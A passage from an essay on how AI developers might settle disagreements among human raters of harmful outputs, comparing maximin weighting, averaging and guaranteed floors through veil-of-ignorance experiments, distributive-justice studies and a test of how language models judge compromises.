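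Their headline figure averages the most harmful 5 percent of a model's responses. This worst-case measure gives priority to the worst prompts rather than to the judge who objects most. Two models with almost the same average risk, 0.46 and 0.45, scored 3.50 and 3.78 on it. It is useful for spotting rare failures, but it doesn't show how to settle a disagreement over one response.

### How datasets settle disagreements now

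The usual practice gives a lone objector very little influence. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, reward models learn to predict the majority label, and high-disagreement items are often filtered out or given less weight. Filtering removes the cases in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting the strongest objector decide.

| Dataset or method | How it handles a split | Effect of a lone objection |
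|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Majority of three | None on the final label |
| *DisaBench* | A fifth rater decides | Prevails if the fifth rater agrees |
| *PluriHarms* | Keeps all 100 ratings | One hundredth of the mean, if a developer averages them |
| Mishra and colleagues | Most common score in each group, with ties going to the harshest | Prevails only in a tie |
| *SHARP* | Smooth maximum over three model judges | Large if the judges are far apart |

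None of these gives a single human objector all the weight as a general rule. The tie-break that Mishra and colleagues use comes closest. If a group gives an image two ratings, 0 and 4, the scores tie and the group's score is 4, as under maximin weighting. If the ratings are 0, 0 and 4, the group's score is 0 and the objector has no effect. The team used these scores to study how groups rate images and did not train a model on them.

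Wang and colleagues mention a procedure that Weidinger and colleagues introduced in 2024. Annotators give a graded rating and write down their reasons, and arbitrators review the disagreements before deciding the final label. This amounts to asking objectors for their reasons, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend. It takes more work than using the harshest score, but a developer could reserve it for the items raters disagree about most.

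## Experiments on which rule people choose

Dataset designers usually decide how to settle disagreements among raters without asking anyone else. If people who did not know how a rule would affect them chose one that prioritized the worst-off, a developer would have a reason to adopt maximin weighting without resolving the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite one experiment of this kind, but older experiments had different results.

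### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for money, each in a randomly assigned field. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could harvest extra trees for the group, and the participant chose whether its principle would be to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. Under the second principle, the assistant went to the densest fields, so it helped people who were already doing well.

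Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which field was theirs, while the control group already knew theirs when choosing. Each participant was grouped with three bots, but the researchers said so beforehand only in the fourth study.

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of the first study | 2.6 |
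| 3 | 707 | Participants played the harvest as a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | Neutral labels replaced the descriptions | No reliable difference |

The odds ratio compares the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off with the same odds in the control group. A ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference.

Gabriel and McKee (2023) report in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary of the research for DeepMind, that almost 75 percent of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, compared with almost 25 percent of the control group. The rest of each group chose the largest harvest. But according to the description of their chart, the control bar is half as tall as the other, which would put the control group's share nearer 37 percent. Shares of 75 and 25 percent correspond to an odds ratio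 of 9, close to the first study's. The two largest studies had much lower ratios, so the typical gap is probably smaller, although the published ratios also adjust for people's positions.

In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of who would get what, but knew the principles only as "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. Another possible explanation is that participants could tell from the words "most disadvantaged" which answer was supposed to be right. The study was also the smallest of the five, so it might have missed a modest effect.

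### Fairness, risk and politics

Weidinger and colleagues measured how well several factors predicted choices behind the veil, because Rawls's critics often suspect that people there protect the worst-off only out of fear of being in that position themselves. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when they explained their choice accounted for 51.2 percent of the variation. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent, position on a liberal–conservative scale for 2.5 percent, and position on a left–right scale for 1.0 percent.

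The last figure is not comparable with the others because it comes from explanations people gave after making their choice, while the measures of risk and politics came from general questionnaires. Someone who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness, whatever their original motive.

The fourth study gives another reason for doubt, because the veil made participants more likely to choose to help the worst-off even though they knew that no other person would gain or lose. The other principle would have produced more trees on average, so they gave up part of their own expected bonus. Perhaps they applied a habit of fairness to bots, or perhaps they were protecting themselves in case they got a bad field.

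### When people learned their positions

After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose if there were another round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer help them in the new field. The table shows how many of them kept their first choice in the second study.

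| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Knew their position |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Largest harvest | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that reasoning behind the veil leads people to choices they continue to endorse. However, part of the difference between the groups may come from who chose the principle in each. People in the control group with sparse fields could choose to help the worst-off because they wanted the trees for themselves, and they then had reason to drop the principle once they had a dense field. Nobody behind the veil could choose it for that reason. The veil may therefore have prevented some people from choosing the principle selfishly, without making anyone more committed to fairness. A third of those who chose the principle behind the veil gave it up when it stopped helping them. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made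 no reliable difference to whether people kept their choice.

### Sharing out help and judging harm

The choice was about who should receive help, not whose judgment of harm should count. Anyone could identify the worst-off player by counting trees. When raters disagree about a reply, they may also disagree about who would suffer from it, and the person who gives the lowest score may not be affected at all. A rater can also make their objection the strongest by giving a lower score, whereas a player could not become the worst-off by claiming to be.

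The result has some bearing on the choice between levels and complaints. Suppose a sparse field yields 10 trees and a dense one 40, and the assistant can add 5 trees in the sparse field or 15 in the dense one. Helping the sparse field raises the lowest harvest from 10 to 15. But the owner of the dense field then misses out on 15 trees, while the owner of the sparse field would miss out on only 5 if the assistant helped the dense field. The complaint reading therefore favours maximising the total harvest, which most people behind the veil rejected.

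The experiment also gave people an especially good reason to help the worst-off, who were in that position by pure chance. In their literature survey *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report near consensus that society should reward effort and compensate people for bad luck. They also describe a 1984 study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, in which Israeli students considered redistribution more legitimate when it met needs than when it satisfied tastes. People who think this way would presumably resist maximin weighting, which gives a dislike of informal language the same force as a fear of injury whenever the two lead to the same score.

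### Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum

The participants in the harvesting studies had only two options, so anyone who wanted a compromise had to pick whichever was closer. Experiments that began in the 1980s offered more options. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle.

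Schokkaert and Tarroux give the counts for one of the team's experiments from that year. Groups discussed four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

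Every group reached agreement, as Rawls would have predicted, but 25 of the 27 groups chose the floor. Of the 149 individuals, 109 (73 percent) also chose it. The group figure overstates the floor's popularity, because a group could agree only if members who preferred something else gave way.

The most popular principle in these experiments is the mixed principle that Rawls considered and rejected. Applied to ratings, it rules out any output that someone rates below a floor, then chooses the one with the highest mean rating from the rest. A developer who adopted it would still have to decide how high to set the floor, which is the hardest part.

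The harvesting studies are consistent with this result, because participants who wanted a guaranteed minimum could not choose one. The closest option was to help the most disadvantaged players. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high total.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that Herne and Suojanen (2004) and Traub and colleagues (2005) also found support for a floor and little for maximin. Muller and Renes (2017) studied a large and varied group of Germans and found much more sympathy for the worst-off. Half chose an equal distribution, 40 percent chose maximin and 10 percent tried to maximise the total.

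In an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), only 14 percent of participants followed maximin when helping the worst-off reduced the total number of points. Each of the 167 participants, all from the University of Mannheim, could move points from a person who had 12 to a person who had none, but half of every point moved was lost. Maximin requires moving 8 points, which leaves both people with 4. Participants who did not know which person they would be moved an average of 3.5 points, leaving one person with 8.5 and the other with 1.75.

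When the same kind of choice was a gamble affecting only themselves, people moved 3.1 points from the good outcome to the bad one. Much of the apparent concern for the worst-off could therefore be caution about risk. Other experiments support this interpretation. Heufer and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of choice for 92 people and found no clear difference for 51 of them. Of the rest, 24 gave more to the poorer person than they set aside for their own bad outcome, and 17 gave less. These comparisons test the role of risk more directly than the questionnaire in the harvesting studies, because people face the same kind of trade-off with and without another person involved.

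People do not always prefer the income distribution with the higher minimum, even when the mean is the same. Traub and colleagues (2009) asked students in Hannover to rank 12 income distributions. Behind a veil of ignorance, the students gave a slightly better average rank to incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 than to 30 for everyone, although both distributions have a mean of 30 and the second has the higher minimum. The two distributions with the highest minimum, 35, ranked top, but they also had high means.

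### How the question changes the answer

Economists use people's views on income to estimate a parameter like α, which sets how much extra influence low scores have. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study in Finland by Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) that estimated such a parameter in two ways.

The first question asked whether to tax high earners to help low earners, with part of the money lost in the transfer. A majority refused even when the loss was small enough that anyone with an α above 0.5 should have accepted, so the median α was below 0.5. The second question asked people to choose between more equal wages and less equal wages with a higher average. They preferred the more equal wages, which implied a median α above 3. In the running example, A wins when α is below 2 and B wins when it is above 2, so a developer who applied these estimates to ratings would choose A using the first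 and B using the second, although both came from the same population. The estimates may differ because people distrust taxation or favour whichever arrangement the question presents as the starting point.

Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people regularly choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than they do as outside observers. In a survey of 300 people in the Barcelona area, respondents put more weight on preventing deaths when they decided for others than when they chose behind a veil. Raters are more like outside observers, since they have no prospect of becoming the person a reply harms. The results of the harvesting studies may therefore be a poor guide to what people want from a panel of raters.

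Hammond equity, one of the assumptions behind leximin, also has little support. It gives priority to the worse-off of two people, however much the other loses, provided the other remains better off. Amiel and Cowell (1999) tested the much weaker principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if none of it is lost. They asked 620 students to compare incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 with incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13, among other cases. Only 47 percent agreed with the principle when they saw numbers, and 33 percent when they read it in words.

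Some students may have rejected the transfer out of concern for the poorest person. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that it leaves this person, who still has 1, further behind the next poorest.

### Compromises between three groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested aggregation rules more directly. They asked people in the United States to advise a local health department by picking the "best compromise" among three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. The benefit might be a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life.

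A computer generated the disputes by giving every group a benefit of 1, 51 or 101 under each proposal. The team then selected cases where, as in this example, the proposal with the highest sum of benefits differs from the one with the highest Nash product.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
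| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

Proposal two has the largest sum, and proposal three has the largest Nash product. In cases like this, 54 percent of answers followed the Nash product and 17 percent followed the sum when people saw only the numbers. When they also saw charts, 67 to 76 percent followed the Nash product and 11 to 18 percent followed the sum. The charts do not seem to have pushed people towards the Nash product, because support for it was highest with a chart that showed the sum as an area.

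These results show that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing, but not that they prefer the Nash product to maximin. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the Nash product can conflict only if one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives one group 1 and the others 101, and maximin then always favors the same proposal as the Nash product. A participant who cared only about the worst-off group, or only about equality, would have given the same answers.

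Moore and colleagues also tested maximin separately, on disputes where it and the Nash product differ, and report a strong preference for the Nash product. This result also depends on the choice of numbers. When the only possible benefits are 1, 51 and 101, leximin and the Nash product rank every proposal in the same order, so maximin and the Nash product differ only where maximin leaves a tie. The team's second set of disputes is more useful because it draws benefits from the whole range between 1 and 101. For example, maximin ranks 40 for every group above 30, 90 and 90, while the Nash product ranks the unequal proposal higher. A preference for the Nash product in cases like this is evidence against maximin as an ordinary idea of compromise.

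This evidence is about groups, however, because the benefits were group averages and nobody saw how the worst-off individual would fare. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only a fifth of applicants passed the entry test.

Other rules could also explain the answers. Moore and colleagues considered one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. At two moderate settings of the penalty, it gave the same result as the Nash product in every dispute they examined. They also cite an experiment by Bruner in which people preferred the highest total to maximin, so people do not always choose a rule that favours the worst-off.

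The team then estimated how often the sum and the Nash product would give different results in existing data. In a collection of judgments about whether various acts are acceptable, the results differed in only 3 of 291 comparisons between demographic groups. In one of the three, children doing risky things came out as okay under the sum and bad under the Nash product. In a much larger collection that lists values for and against an action, the results differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 percent. These estimates are rough because they depend on how researchers turn each dataset into numbers.

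### What language models chose

Moore and colleagues gave several language models the same disputes, replacing the charts with written calculations. When the two rules led to different choices, OpenAI's GPT-4 followed the Nash product in 83 to 93 percent of its answers and never followed the sum. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave similar answers, while an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, seemed to be guessing.

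GPT-4 did much worse when both rules recommended the same proposal, choosing it in 40 to 65 percent of its answers, compared with 64 to 76 percent for people who saw charts. Without any aid, people and GPT-4 did about equally badly, choosing it 42 and 40 percent of the time.

A model that picked equal numbers would produce some of this pattern, because the option with the highest Nash product gave each group 51 in every conflict. That cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 did better than chance at finding the shared recommendation when the numbers varied freely. It could also calculate the sum and the product when asked, but apparently had difficulty determining when to use them.

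The models are several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently. A developer who lets a model judge compromises would still need to test it both on cases where the rules agree and on cases where they conflict. Otherwise, a preference for equal numbers could look like a considered commitment to fairness.

### What acceptance can justify

None of these experiments asked people whether the strongest objector should decide, or whether anyone should have a veto over a reply. A direct test could show people a reply with its ratings and ask which rule should settle the disagreement. They would choose before learning whether they were the user who wanted the answer, the rater who objected, or someone the answer might endanger. The options should include a floor, because it was so popular with the groups in 1987.

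If most people in such a test chose maximin weighting, the result would help a company justify imposing the rule on everyone who uses its model. Weidinger and colleagues propose the veil of ignorance so that developers do not build in their own values just because they hold them. If people chose a rule when they understood it, had real alternatives and did not know how it would affect them, their choice would justify the rule better than the developer's own belief that it was fair. Their support would also matter in practice because, as Schokkaert and Tarroux observe, it is nearly impossible to implement a theory of justice in a democracy without enough public backing.

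A survey alone would not give a company this authority. The people in the harvesting studies lived in the United Kingdom, and those who judged compromises lived in the United States, but language models have users in many other countries. Nobody authorised the participants to decide for anyone else. Coyne sets a stricter condition for giving annotators authority, requiring that the group be random or representative and that the developer agree to accept its decisions.

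The result of a vote on rules depends on how the votes are counted. In the 1987 experiment, 73 percent of individuals preferred the floor, which seems to settle the matter if the majority decides. Under maximin weighting, the person who most disliked the floor would decide instead. A majority can consistently adopt a rule that protects minorities, as voters do when they approve a bill of rights. But anyone who defends maximin weighting by appealing to such a vote has to explain why the strongest objector should have the final say on a single reply but not on the rule for judging all replies.

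People's acceptance of a rule does much less to show that the rule identifies harm correctly. A popular vote cannot settle how often the strongest objector has noticed a danger that others missed, because that is a factual question. A majority that doesn't notice a harm may also fail to notice that its preferred rule allows it.

Public opinion is more useful for deciding which errors to risk. Researchers can measure how often a rule lets a harmful reply through or blocks a harmless one, but how bad each error is depends partly on what people value.

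Schokkaert and Tarroux think surveys can also contribute to moral reasoning. Philosophers test principles against their judgments about particular cases, and those judgments may reflect their own position as well-paid professors. Asking a wider range of people can correct for this, but their first answers may not be their considered views. In small studies of health inequality by Robson and colleagues (2017) and Cookson and colleagues (2018), people became less averse to inequality after learning more about the implications of their choices or hearing arguments about it.

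Low support does not refute maximin either. The 86 percent of participants in Mannheim who did not follow it may have had good reasons, or may have been thinking about their own winnings.
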